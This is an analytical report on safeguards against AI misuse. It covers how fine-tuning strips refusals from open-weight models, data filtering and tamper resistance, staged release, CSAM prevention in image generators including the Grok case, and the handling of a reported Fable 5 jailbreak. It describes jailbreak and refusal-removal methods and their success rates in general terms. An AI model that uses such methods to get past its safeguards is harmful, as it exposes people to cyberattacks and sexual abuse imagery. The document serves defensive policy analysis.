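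An honest operator may not be enough to protect an open model from misuse. In January 2026, *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* (Vicens) described thousands of servers running open models outside the controls of the major platforms. Researchers found hundreds of cases in which someone had removed the model's guardrails. They also warned that criminals could take over such servers.

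### How easily refusals come off

A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but further training can remove it. The further training has little to undo, because refusal training mostly changes how an answer begins.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of nine kinds of tampering (changes to a model's weights or internal activity) on each of 21 open-weight models. It used StrongREJECT to score the answers to harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 1 (most harmful). It counted only altered models that kept at least 90 per cent of their score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, since a model that complies with every request but has lost its abilities is of little use to a criminal.

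Every model had at least one altered version that scored above 0.74. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no special defence, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Greater size didn't seem to protect a model, as a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 reached 0.93 in a smaller trial. Further training on harmless material also weakened refusals, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents may make it less safe without noticing.

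Removing refusals used to take time and expertise, but it became much easier in the months before May 2026, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Many users don't have to do it themselves, because others have already shared thousands of altered text models. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make that retraining difficult.

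### Leaving the knowledge out

A model can't reveal what it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed mainly in how much biology the researchers had removed from that text.

The filter began with a list of terms associated with dangerous biology. The strictest version removed every document that contained two or more of them, about 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main training set. In the last stage of training, a milder version used a small classifier to identify harmless documents and keep them, which reduced the share removed from 9.4 to 5.0 per cent. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the total computation.

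O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. In the public version of this test, always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent, while random guessing should score 25. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general abilities showed no decline.

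The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 training steps. The models withstood this, while earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps at most. This is the best result for any safeguard on an open-weight model, but the attack used only about 0.06 per cent as much text as the original training and took around 17 hours on two processors. A government or a well-funded group could mount a far larger attack.

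Filtering does much less when the user supplies the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A different defence, circuit breaking, trains a model so that harmful text scrambles its internal activity. This stopped the model from using the abstract. The two methods together resisted more kinds of attack than either alone, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

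O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model offers limited help in such cases, because the person could have found and read the paper without it. That is convincing for a trained biologist, but a novice may need the model to explain the paper. GAO's investigators also found that platforms could help an attacker just by assembling public information quickly.

The study also leaves open how well filtering would work in a much larger model. Even the unfiltered model answered only about half the questions on the public test correctly. A more capable model might infer more of the missing facts, or learn them from the few documents a filter misses. Casper and colleagues cite a test on gpt-oss in which one form of filtering was ineffective. They suggest that filtering works for whole fields of science but not for niche scientific topics.

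Filtering training data may help least with hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Hacking is also the area where open models have caused the most concern in 2026. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a company could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users the complete one. The company would have to keep the complete model's weights private.

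*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went further than filtering. It alternated ordinary training with steps that made the model worse at predicting text on an unwanted subject, using medicine as a stand-in. Bringing a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way up to the level of an unfiltered one took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. Stronger suppression also made the model somewhat worse at predicting the text it was supposed to learn, although this trade-off improved with size. The method is promising, but the result may not hold for models hundreds of times larger.

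### Training a model to resist tampering

Other researchers leave the knowledge in the model and try to make the safeguards harder to remove, for example by simulating an attacker's retraining while they train the model. Hossain and colleagues tested several of these defences, with mostly poor results.

The best defence, TAR, lowered the worst harmfulness score of one Llama model by 0.12. But it also cut the model's score on the general test from about 45 to 18 per cent, before any attack. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and part came from answers in the wrong format. Two other defences left Llama models scoring about as well as random guessing, and attackers could still make them comply with harmful requests.

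After the researchers had tuned a defence called Booster, it cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 under a deliberately weakened attack. Under the full attack, the model still scored at least 0.82 with every version of Booster they tried. Booster may therefore help a business avoid damaging a model's safeguards by accident, but it would not stop someone trying to remove them.

Developers of tamper-resistant defences have often claimed that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best lasted only several hundred. Buyers have little reason to rely on a claim of tamper resistance until someone other than the developer has tested it.

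### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can offer a model through its own service first, see how people use it, and publish the weights later. The Chinese company Z.ai did this in August 2026 with GLM-5.3. It said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments.

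*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said this was the first time, to their knowledge, that a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Z.ai also screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Critics told Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that such safeguards become harder to enforce after people download the model.

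The critics were right. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which simple techniques got past the released model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the result is unsurprising for a model running without outside filters.

Staged release is still worthwhile, because a developer who finds a serious danger during the trial can decide not to publish the weights. Defenders can also use the time to fix software flaws. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But two weeks is very little time to fix that many, and the protection ends when the weights come out.

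### Hosts and cloud services

Most people get open models from a few websites, which could refuse to carry versions altered for harmful use. CFG's policy report *Beyond the binary* says the platforms that distribute models are among those that should act. Casper and colleagues accept that removing a model from these platforms can make it much less accessible. However, people can still share existing copies privately or upload them elsewhere under another name.

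The companies that run open models for paying customers could do more, since they can install filters, keep records and close accounts. These companies matter most for the largest models. Storing GLM-5.3's 320 billion parameters at one byte each takes about 320 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has, so many users will have to pay someone else to run it.

A criminal can avoid these checks by renting computers from a cloud company and installing the model there. The cloud company knows who is paying but doesn't normally read the prompts. Smaller models can run on a computer at home, with no company involved. There is also much less evidence for such duties than for data filtering, because no experiment has compared misuse with and without them.

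### How do open and closed models compare?

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, gave open and closed models the same harmful requests. It tested the closed models with their companies' filters switched on and ran the open ones on its own servers. The closed models therefore had more protection, as they would against a real attacker.

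GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about computer attacks, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But when CAISI asked it to develop working attacks on ten software flaws without stating a malicious purpose, the model never refused. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the US models, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models.

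CAISI describes these results as a lower bound on the risk because it did not test versions with the refusals removed. Every test that attacks an open model only with prompts has the same limit. In Anthropic's tests, the attacks that worked on GLM-5.3 all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. In Gray Swan's November contest, contestants did not know which models they were attacking. Their attempts succeeded 38 times as often against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from Nvidia's open-weight family, as against GPT-6.1 Terra, a closed model. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported in December that open models also fared worst in a comparison of AI agents.

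Weak safeguards matter less if a model can't do much harm. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models were as good at computer attacks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025. Open models were also cheaper to use. A long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

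ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack. CAISI's scores on it show how quickly the open models are improving. CAISI tested the closed models with their filters off to measure their full ability.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Open | 21% |
| Kimi K3 (summer 2026) | Open | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38% |
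| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Closed | 41% |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Closed, restricted | 57% |

CAISI published the result for Kimi K3, another Chinese model, weeks after the one for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 then scored 84.5 per cent on a different test, which involved finding known flaws, and beat Fable 5. Fasano and colleagues consider GLM-5.3 strong at building complete attacks without human help, as they do Mythos Preview. If they are right, an open model reached this ability about four months after the first closed one.

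The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3, an open model, completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an open model, but it was still behind the leading closed models. Even so, a filter on a closed model may keep a new hacking ability from the public for only about half a year.

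### Should developers release the weights?

Open weights have benefits. A hospital or a law firm can run an open model without sending its records to anyone, and no provider can change or discontinue the model once it is in use. Researchers can also look inside it, as they did in much of the work on refusal signals. AISI's staff rely on open weights for some of their safety research. NTIA, a US government agency, said in a 2024 review that open models take some control of the market away from a few large developers. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

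Open models also help defenders. Z.ai argues that small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software should have advanced tools without needing permission from a company that keeps its models closed. Hugging Face's switch to an open model during its July investigation supports this argument.

The main argument against release is that nobody can reverse it. Three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models with advanced hacking skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also favours caution, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants the United States to develop more open models. All three have money at stake, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that both open and closed models need.

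Much of the dispute turns on marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds to what people could already do:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The second term includes search engines, textbooks, earlier open models and closed models that an attacker could jailbreak. If a dozen equally capable open models are already available, a thirteenth adds almost no risk. A closed model with weak safeguards also reduces the marginal risk of an open one. But NTIA notes that open weights could help people who can't jailbreak a closed model, so a jailbreak that only experts can find should count for less.

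Marginal risk is the right measure for a single release, but it can mislead when developers apply it repeatedly. Suppose each new model increases the expected harm by 3 per cent over the one before. Every developer can truthfully call its contribution small, yet after 20 releases the expected harm has risen by about 80 per cent (1.03²⁰ ≈ 1.81). Developers would see this increase if they compared each new model with the models available at a fixed date, as well as with its latest rival.

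The comparison should also use the model as an attacker would have it, retrained and without filters. By that standard, an open model that only matches existing ones in biology or hacking is usually safe enough to publish, and the decision should rest on the benefits of openness. The case for holding back is strongest for the first open model with a dangerous ability, because it changes what everyone can do and later developers will cite it to justify their own releases.

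## What stops image generators from producing sexual abuse material?

Capable open-weight image generators have circulated for years, so it is too late to debate whether to publish their weights. Offenders retrain these models on abuse imagery or on pictures of a particular child and sell the results to each other, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a UK government factsheet. A hosted service is easier to protect because the provider can check every request and picture.

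Providers have to prevent users from generating child sexual abuse material (CSAM), whatever the user's purpose, and sexual images of real adults who didn't agree to them. Nobody can tell from an image alone whether the adult in it consented.

### What do the figures count?

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds CSAM online and works to get it removed, counts the files its analysts have confirmed. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos for 2025, 14 per cent more than in 2024. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, according to IWF's *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM* (2026). The 2024 total works out to about 7,040 files (8,029 ÷ 1.14), nearly all still images, so the number of still images fell by roughly a third in 2025.

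It has since risen again. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports 6,310 AI images in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025. (Subtracting the videos from IWF's 2025 total gives 4,586, which IWF may have corrected later.) The new figure covers only still images (InternetUA, *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми*, 2026), so it can't be compared with the earlier figure of 8,029.

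IWF also counts reports, each of which can contain many files. It received 491 reports with realistic AI-generated CSAM in 2025, up from 193, according to its *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). IWF confirmed 311,610 reports in total that year, according to the government factsheet, so AI material appeared in roughly one in 600. But the AI material tends to be extreme, and IWF placed 65 per cent of the AI videos in its most severe category.

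| Count | Unit | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IWF: AI images and videos | Files | about 7,040 | 8,029 | – |
| IWF: AI videos | Files | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| IWF: AI still images | Files | about 7,030 | 4,512 | 6,310 |
| IWF: reports with AI material | Reports | 193 | 491 | – |
| NCMEC: reports with a link to AI | Reports | 67,000 | more than 400,000 | – |
| Report Remove: suspected fakes | Reports from children | – | 397 | 420 |

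The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States bases its much larger numbers on reports of suspected abuse from technology companies and the public. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* at first put the 2025 total at 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI. But 1.1 million of them came from Amazon's AI services and contained nothing an investigator could act on. By August 2026, NCMEC had changed the total to "more than 400,000" and no longer mentioned Amazon.

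Even in the lower total, only about 7,000 reports are known to concern users who generated or possessed AI CSAM. More than 145,000 concern people who used AI to engage with or alter an existing CSAM file, with no text prompt in the report. In another 30,000, the user uploaded a file and typed a prompt to try to generate CSAM. Companies found CSAM in training data in 12,000 cases, and about 3,000 reports involve other uses, such as exploitation by chat. For the remaining 200,000 or more, NCMEC can't tell how anyone used AI.

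NCMEC received 21.3 million reports of all kinds in 2025 (*The Work Never Stops*, 2026), so about 2 per cent of them were linked to AI. Both organisations can count only what somebody detects, so the numbers will rise when a company starts scanning its uploads, even if offenders do nothing new.

Some AI-generated CSAM depicts real children who are easy to identify. NCMEC knows of more than 275 direct victims from 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. In Britain, children can report sexual images of themselves to Report Remove. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports of images that children believed someone had faked, but CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that some may have been made with ordinary editing software.

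No comparable central count exists for adults. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to sexual deepfakes, including 46 women, or roughly one in six of the women in the parliament. That count includes leftover search results and pages that only advertise an image generator beside a politician's portrait. Manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women, were online at the time, or about one in 35 of the women.

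### Grok and the missing filter

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into his social network, X. In late 2025 and early 2026, anyone on X could have Grok alter a photograph of a real person by typing a few words. Users digitally undressed children and adults this way, and the pictures spread on X, as Vergnolle (2026) recounts in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

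Estimates of the scale measure different things. Computer Weekly reports that the research group AI Forensics examined images from around 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. The group found that 53 per cent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81 per cent of those images showed people who appeared to be women. Minimal attire includes swimwear, and some users may have been editing pictures of themselves.

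Vergnolle writes that Grok produced at least 23,000 CSAM images. The number is an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which sampled 20,000 of about 4.6 million images and counted the sexualised ones that seemed to show children. The estimate implies about 100 such images in the sample, so chance alone could make it wrong by around 20 per cent in either direction. Some of the images may also fall outside the legal definition of CSAM. "At least" is therefore too strong, but the true number was very probably in the thousands.

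In mid-January, X said that Grok would stop undressing real people in places where this is illegal (IT Brief UK, *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk*, 2026). But Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when the user said outright that those people had not consented (reported in The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026). In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's own website (summarised in Clubic, *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis*, 2026). SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, has estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million.

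Jailbreaks were hardly needed in the first weeks, because Grok had almost no safeguard to get past and complied with plain requests. Some of the images made after January probably came from jailbreaks, since Clubic reports that guides to getting round the new restrictions circulate openly. The Reuters result did not come from a jailbreak, because a request that mentions the lack of consent is about as easy to recognise as a harmful request can be.

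If someone defeats a company's filter, the company needs better research and quicker repairs, but a company without a filter first has to decide to build one, using methods its competitors already have. Vergnolle believes that xAI removed its guardrails or never built them for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Nobody has proved that motive, but the reported staffing is consistent with safety being a low priority. Grok's safety team apparently had two or three people for most of 2025, and the product had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

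### Where the investigations stand

The British regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January, and the UK's data protection regulator followed on 3 February. None of the three had announced a final decision on Grok by early December.

Ofcom found that some accounts could be used to view pornography on X without proof of the user's age, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October. X fixed this at once, and Ofcom has narrowed its case to focus on whether X protected people in Britain from illegal content. It is still gathering evidence. If it finds reasonable grounds, it must issue a provisional notice and hear X's reply before it can impose a fine. It has promised another update this year.

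Ofcom can't investigate the separate Grok app for creating illegal images. In February, Ofcom (2026) said that the Online Safety Act mostly covers content that users share with each other or find through a search. It usually doesn't cover a picture that a chatbot makes for one person in a private conversation. Ofcom may therefore be able to act on an image on X but not on the same image in the app, although the person in the picture is harmed either way. In July, the Labour MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*.

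The Commission's case depends partly on what X told it in the risk assessments that very large platforms have to carry out every year. Vergnolle read X's three reports and found that X hadn't assessed Grok in any of them and had rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item" in one. She argues that if the EU can't enforce its rules when the content is so clearly illegal, it will do no better with disinformation. She seems right about the evidence, but a case about CSAM can still be slow for procedural reasons.

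### Cleaning the training data

A developer's first chance to prevent abuse is when selecting the training data. Many image generators were trained on pictures from LAION-5B, a public list of nearly six billion links to captioned web images. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list contained 3,226 suspected links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM), of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. The suspected links made up fewer than one in a million, which explains how they could go unnoticed, but a model can learn from rare examples. Every new training run on those pictures also misused the same children again.

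LAION, the German non-profit behind the list, withdrew it. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, having removed 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations. Developers who start from the new version avoid the known material, but the cleaning did not change models already trained on the old list or remove copies of it from other people's computers.

Removing every CSAM image from the training data would still not be enough, because an image generator can combine things it has learned separately. For example, it can draw an astronaut on a horse without having seen one. If it has learned to draw both children and adult sexual content, it may be able to combine those too. Google, Meta, OpenAI and several other developers therefore agreed with the child-safety organisation Thorn in 2024 to keep depictions of children apart from adult sexual content in their training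 data.

The simplest way to stop an image generator from producing sexual abuse material is to leave all sexual content out of its training data. Most businesses lose nothing by this, though it can make a model worse at figure drawing or medical illustration. It also works better than filtering dangerous biology out of a text model's training data, since hardly any legitimate task depends on the missing material.

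### Checking the request and the picture

The next safeguard is a filter on the request. Text classifiers work here as they do for chatbots, but many image services also accept a photograph, which can be harmful in combination with the text. A holiday snapshot is harmless by itself, and so are most of the words that people used to misuse Grok. A filter that checks the photograph and the text separately may pass both. This weakness led Anthropic to check answers together with their requests.

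An image service can refuse to undress or sexualise any photograph of a real person, whoever uploads it. The service can't ask the woman in the photograph whether she consents, and with this rule it doesn't have to guess. The rule does inconvenience a few people who want such pictures of themselves.

An output check examines the finished picture before the user sees it. If the service bans all sexual images, one classifier that recognises nudity and sexual poses can do most of the checking. A service that allows adult content also has to judge how old the people look, and software is bad at telling a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old.

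Suppose an age estimator's errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of three years, and the service blocks sexual images of anyone who appears to be under 18. A 17-year-old would pass as an adult 37 per cent of the time. Blocking everyone who appears to be under 25 would reduce that to 0.4 per cent, but would also block about 91 per cent of 21-year-olds. An invented person has no true age to compare the estimate with. A company that sells adult images therefore has a much harder filtering problem than one that doesn't, and needs a larger safety team.

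Video is harder to filter than still images because each clip gives a classifier many chances to make a mistake. A ten-second clip at 24 frames a second has 240 frames. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless frames and its errors are independent, it will raise a false alarm on about 21 per cent of harmless clips of that length (1 − 0.999²⁴⁰ ≈ 0.21). The real figure would be lower because neighbouring frames look alike. A service can also reduce false alarms by requiring several suspicious frames before it blocks a clip, but a brief harmful scene is then more likely to pass.

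### Erasing a concept

Some researchers try to remove an idea from a trained model. An image generator typically predicts the noise in a picture twice at each step, once with the words of the request and once without them. The difference between the two predictions is what the words contribute. In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues at Northeastern University proposed retraining the model so that an unwanted phrase has the opposite effect:

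new prediction with the phrase = old prediction without it − η × (old prediction with it − old prediction without it)

The phrase steers the picture away from the unwanted concept when η is above zero and has no effect when η is zero. The method needs only the concept's name, so a developer can use it without possessing any illegal images.

Erasure holds up poorly against people determined to get around it. Researchers at New York University examined seven erasure methods and found that none had fully removed its target from the model. Later work found that further training on unrelated, harmless pictures can sometimes bring an erased concept back. The likely reason, similar to the one for refusal training, is that erasure weakens the connection between a phrase and a kind of picture but leaves much of the model's ability to draw that picture.

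Erasure is still useful on a hosted service, where users can't alter the model and there are other checks. For example, it makes accidental sexual output less common. But it is weak as the only protection for a model that people can download and alter.

### Matching known images

Platforms have found copies of known CSAM for many years using hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file. An ordinary hash changes completely if one pixel changes. Child-protection tools instead use perceptual hashes, which capture the broad pattern of light and dark, so a resized or slightly altered copy gets a similar code. With a code of 256 ones and zeros, two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 places and two copies in only a few. Software compares each upload with a list of hashes, so nobody has to look at the picture or share the original.

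A newly made image isn't on any list of known abuse material, so its hash won't match anything, however obvious the content would be to a person. Britain's border force has the same problem when it scans travellers' phones against a police database of millions of known files. The scan takes about 15 seconds but, according to the government factsheet, will not detect new material. An image generator can produce new pictures faster than analysts can add them to a list.

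Hash matching is still useful in two ways. First, a service can recognise a known file when someone uploads it, and offenders often start from existing material, as NCMEC's 145,000 reports of people using AI on CSAM files suggest. Second, once an analyst has confirmed an AI image and added its hash, platforms can block further copies, though the image may already have caused harm by then. NCMEC's Take It Down service lets people threatened with an explicit image of themselves request its removal from participating platforms.

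### Marking where an image came from

Provenance marks record that a machine made a picture. One kind is a signed note in the file that lists the program that made the picture and any later edits. Another is a watermark in the pixels. Neither stops anyone from making CSAM, but a mark can help investigators decide what to investigate first. Police have to find real children in danger quickly, and large numbers of convincing fakes waste their time.

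Marks and labels currently do little to identify AI-generated material. NCMEC's staff classed more than 158,000 images and videos from 2023 to 2025 as AI-generated. The companies that reported files over the same period labelled just over 11,000 as AI-generated, about one for every 14 classed by NCMEC's staff, although NCMEC's form has had an option to label them since October 2023.

Missing marks are also hard to interpret. Taking a screenshot can remove the signed note, simple processing can damage a watermark, and an offender with an open-weight model can switch marking off, so an unmarked picture may be real or AI-generated. A valid mark is fairly good evidence that AI was involved, but the picture may still depict a real child whose photograph someone altered, and investigators who treated it as harmless fiction would be making a serious mistake.

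### Testing without breaking the law

Red teams test a chatbot's weapons filter by trying to get weapons advice, but the equivalent test for child sexual abuse material would be a crime. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) explains that in Britain, a developer who creates or possesses such material can be criminally liable even if the purpose is to test a model's safety. As a result, developers know less about this safeguard than about any other, even though nearly everyone considers it the most important.

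Developers use proxy tests, which measure something lawful that should predict whether a system would produce abuse material. They can check whether the model makes sexual images of adults, because a model that can't is much less likely to make them of children. They can send worrying requests to the text filter with the image generator disconnected. They can also try the age estimator on ordinary photographs of children and on lawful pictures of young-looking adults.

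Each of these tests is sensible, but even together they don't show developers how often the whole system fails. The text filter may do well on the requests its developers thought of and miss others. The age estimator may work on photographs but fail on the slightly unreal faces that a generator draws. As with any layered defence, estimating the overall failure rate from separate tests means guessing how much the failures overlap.

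In November 2025 the UK government proposed letting "authorised testers" check, before a model is released, whether it can produce CSAM, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. The testers could be AI developers or child-protection organisations such as the IWF. The Home Office minister Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* that the plan also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

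Parliament has passed the law, but this did not by itself make anyone's tests lawful. The Act lets the Secretary of State make regulations authorising organisations to test, and a developer that no regulation covers is in the same position as before. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, and only certain provisions came into force on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary. In August, the published text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked a related offence, making or possessing a generator adapted for CSAM, as not yet in force.

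The scheme could help a good deal once it operates, but it has limits that ministers can't remove. It protects testers only under British law, so an American company would have to do the work in Britain or find an authorised partner there. Somebody must also grade the results, which means either exposing staff to them or relying on software that makes errors. Even if 3,000 attempts produce nothing illegal, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.1 per cent, which would mean 1,000 illegal images from a million similar requests.

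Open-weight models need a tougher test because offenders don't use them as the developer released them. An authorised tester would have to retrain the model as an offender might and measure how much effort it takes to break the safeguards.

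## How should a reported jailbreak be judged and answered?

Testing before release never finds every weakness, so developers must also handle jailbreaks reported afterwards. Someone must decide how dangerous the technique is, how quickly the developer should fix it, and whether the model can stay available in the meantime. In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic had to make these decisions about Claude Fable 5 without an agreed standard.

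### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt it that bypassed its safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

After learning of Amazon's report, the government placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, on Friday 12 June. The controls required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

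On 26 June, the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fable 5 had been available to the public for three days before it was withdrawn for 19 days.

The government had good reason to worry. By Anthropic's own account, Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and nearly all human experts, and only Fable 5's safeguards kept that ability from the public. A jailbreak might have given it to any user. A suspension is also easier to reverse than a successful attack on a bank or a power grid.

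Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed nothing special. The company tested less capable models on the same material, and many, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty programme, also thought Amazon's report described routine defensive work.

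The comparison is good evidence that the answers in the report gave attackers almost nothing new. It is weaker evidence about what else the technique could have obtained, since researchers may stop once they have proved that a weakness exists. A flaw is also easier to find when it is already known to exist, so the test is fair only if the weaker models got no hints that Fable 5 didn't get.

Researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the safeguards from before and after the episode. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's testers ended up much less worried than the order of 12 June suggests.

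A short pause was defensible while nobody knew how far the technique went, but 19 days is harder to justify, because running a handful of weaker models on the same vulnerabilities should take days at most. Controls based on nationality also suited the problem poorly, since they shut out Americans too, including the defenders whose complaints Stan reported.

Anthropic might instead have sent every cybersecurity request to a weaker model during the investigation and left Fable 5 available for everything else. That would have required a filter that recognised Amazon's prompts as cybersecurity requests. Recognising a request's subject is usually easier than judging whether the request is harmful, but the government would have had to trust a new filter just after learning that someone had got past the old one.

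### The fix and its price

Anthropic worked closely with the government on its stricter classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report 99 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases, the company says, the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The block rate for this technique is a poor guide to how the classifier would handle a different one.

Anthropic did not publish how many more harmless coding requests the new classifier blocks, so it is impossible to say whether the fix was worth the extra interruptions. If programmers send a million harmless requests a day and the classifier wrongly flags an extra 0.1 per cent of them, it would interrupt 1,000 more requests a day in order to withhold help that eight other models would give.

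For a jailbreak this minor, the best response may be to fix it in the next routine update. Anthropic probably couldn't wait that long while its newest model was unavailable. The company has since set up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems.

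### Four scores and a level

In early July, Anthropic published a draft framework for rating jailbreaks. It is meant to help companies and governments discuss the risks, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026). Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners are helping develop it. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale covers only jailbreaks that help with computer attacks, and Anthropic bases the rating on four scores.

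| Axis | What graders ask | What lowers the score | What raises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Scanners or other public models can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works across many kinds of attack |
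| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the known technique into a working attack? | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models, so a jailbreak can be high on one and low on the other. For example, an expert attacker may gain a great deal from a technique that only a very experienced prompter can make work. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists 50 possible flaws and only two are real, the attacker still needs the expertise to pick them out.

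Graders add up the four scores to get an initial level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If each were four times as serious, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 64 times (4³) as serious as a CJS-1, and a developer with 40 CJS-1 jailbreaks in a year would have done better than one with a single CJS-4. The number of jailbreaks is therefore a poor measure of a company's safeguards.

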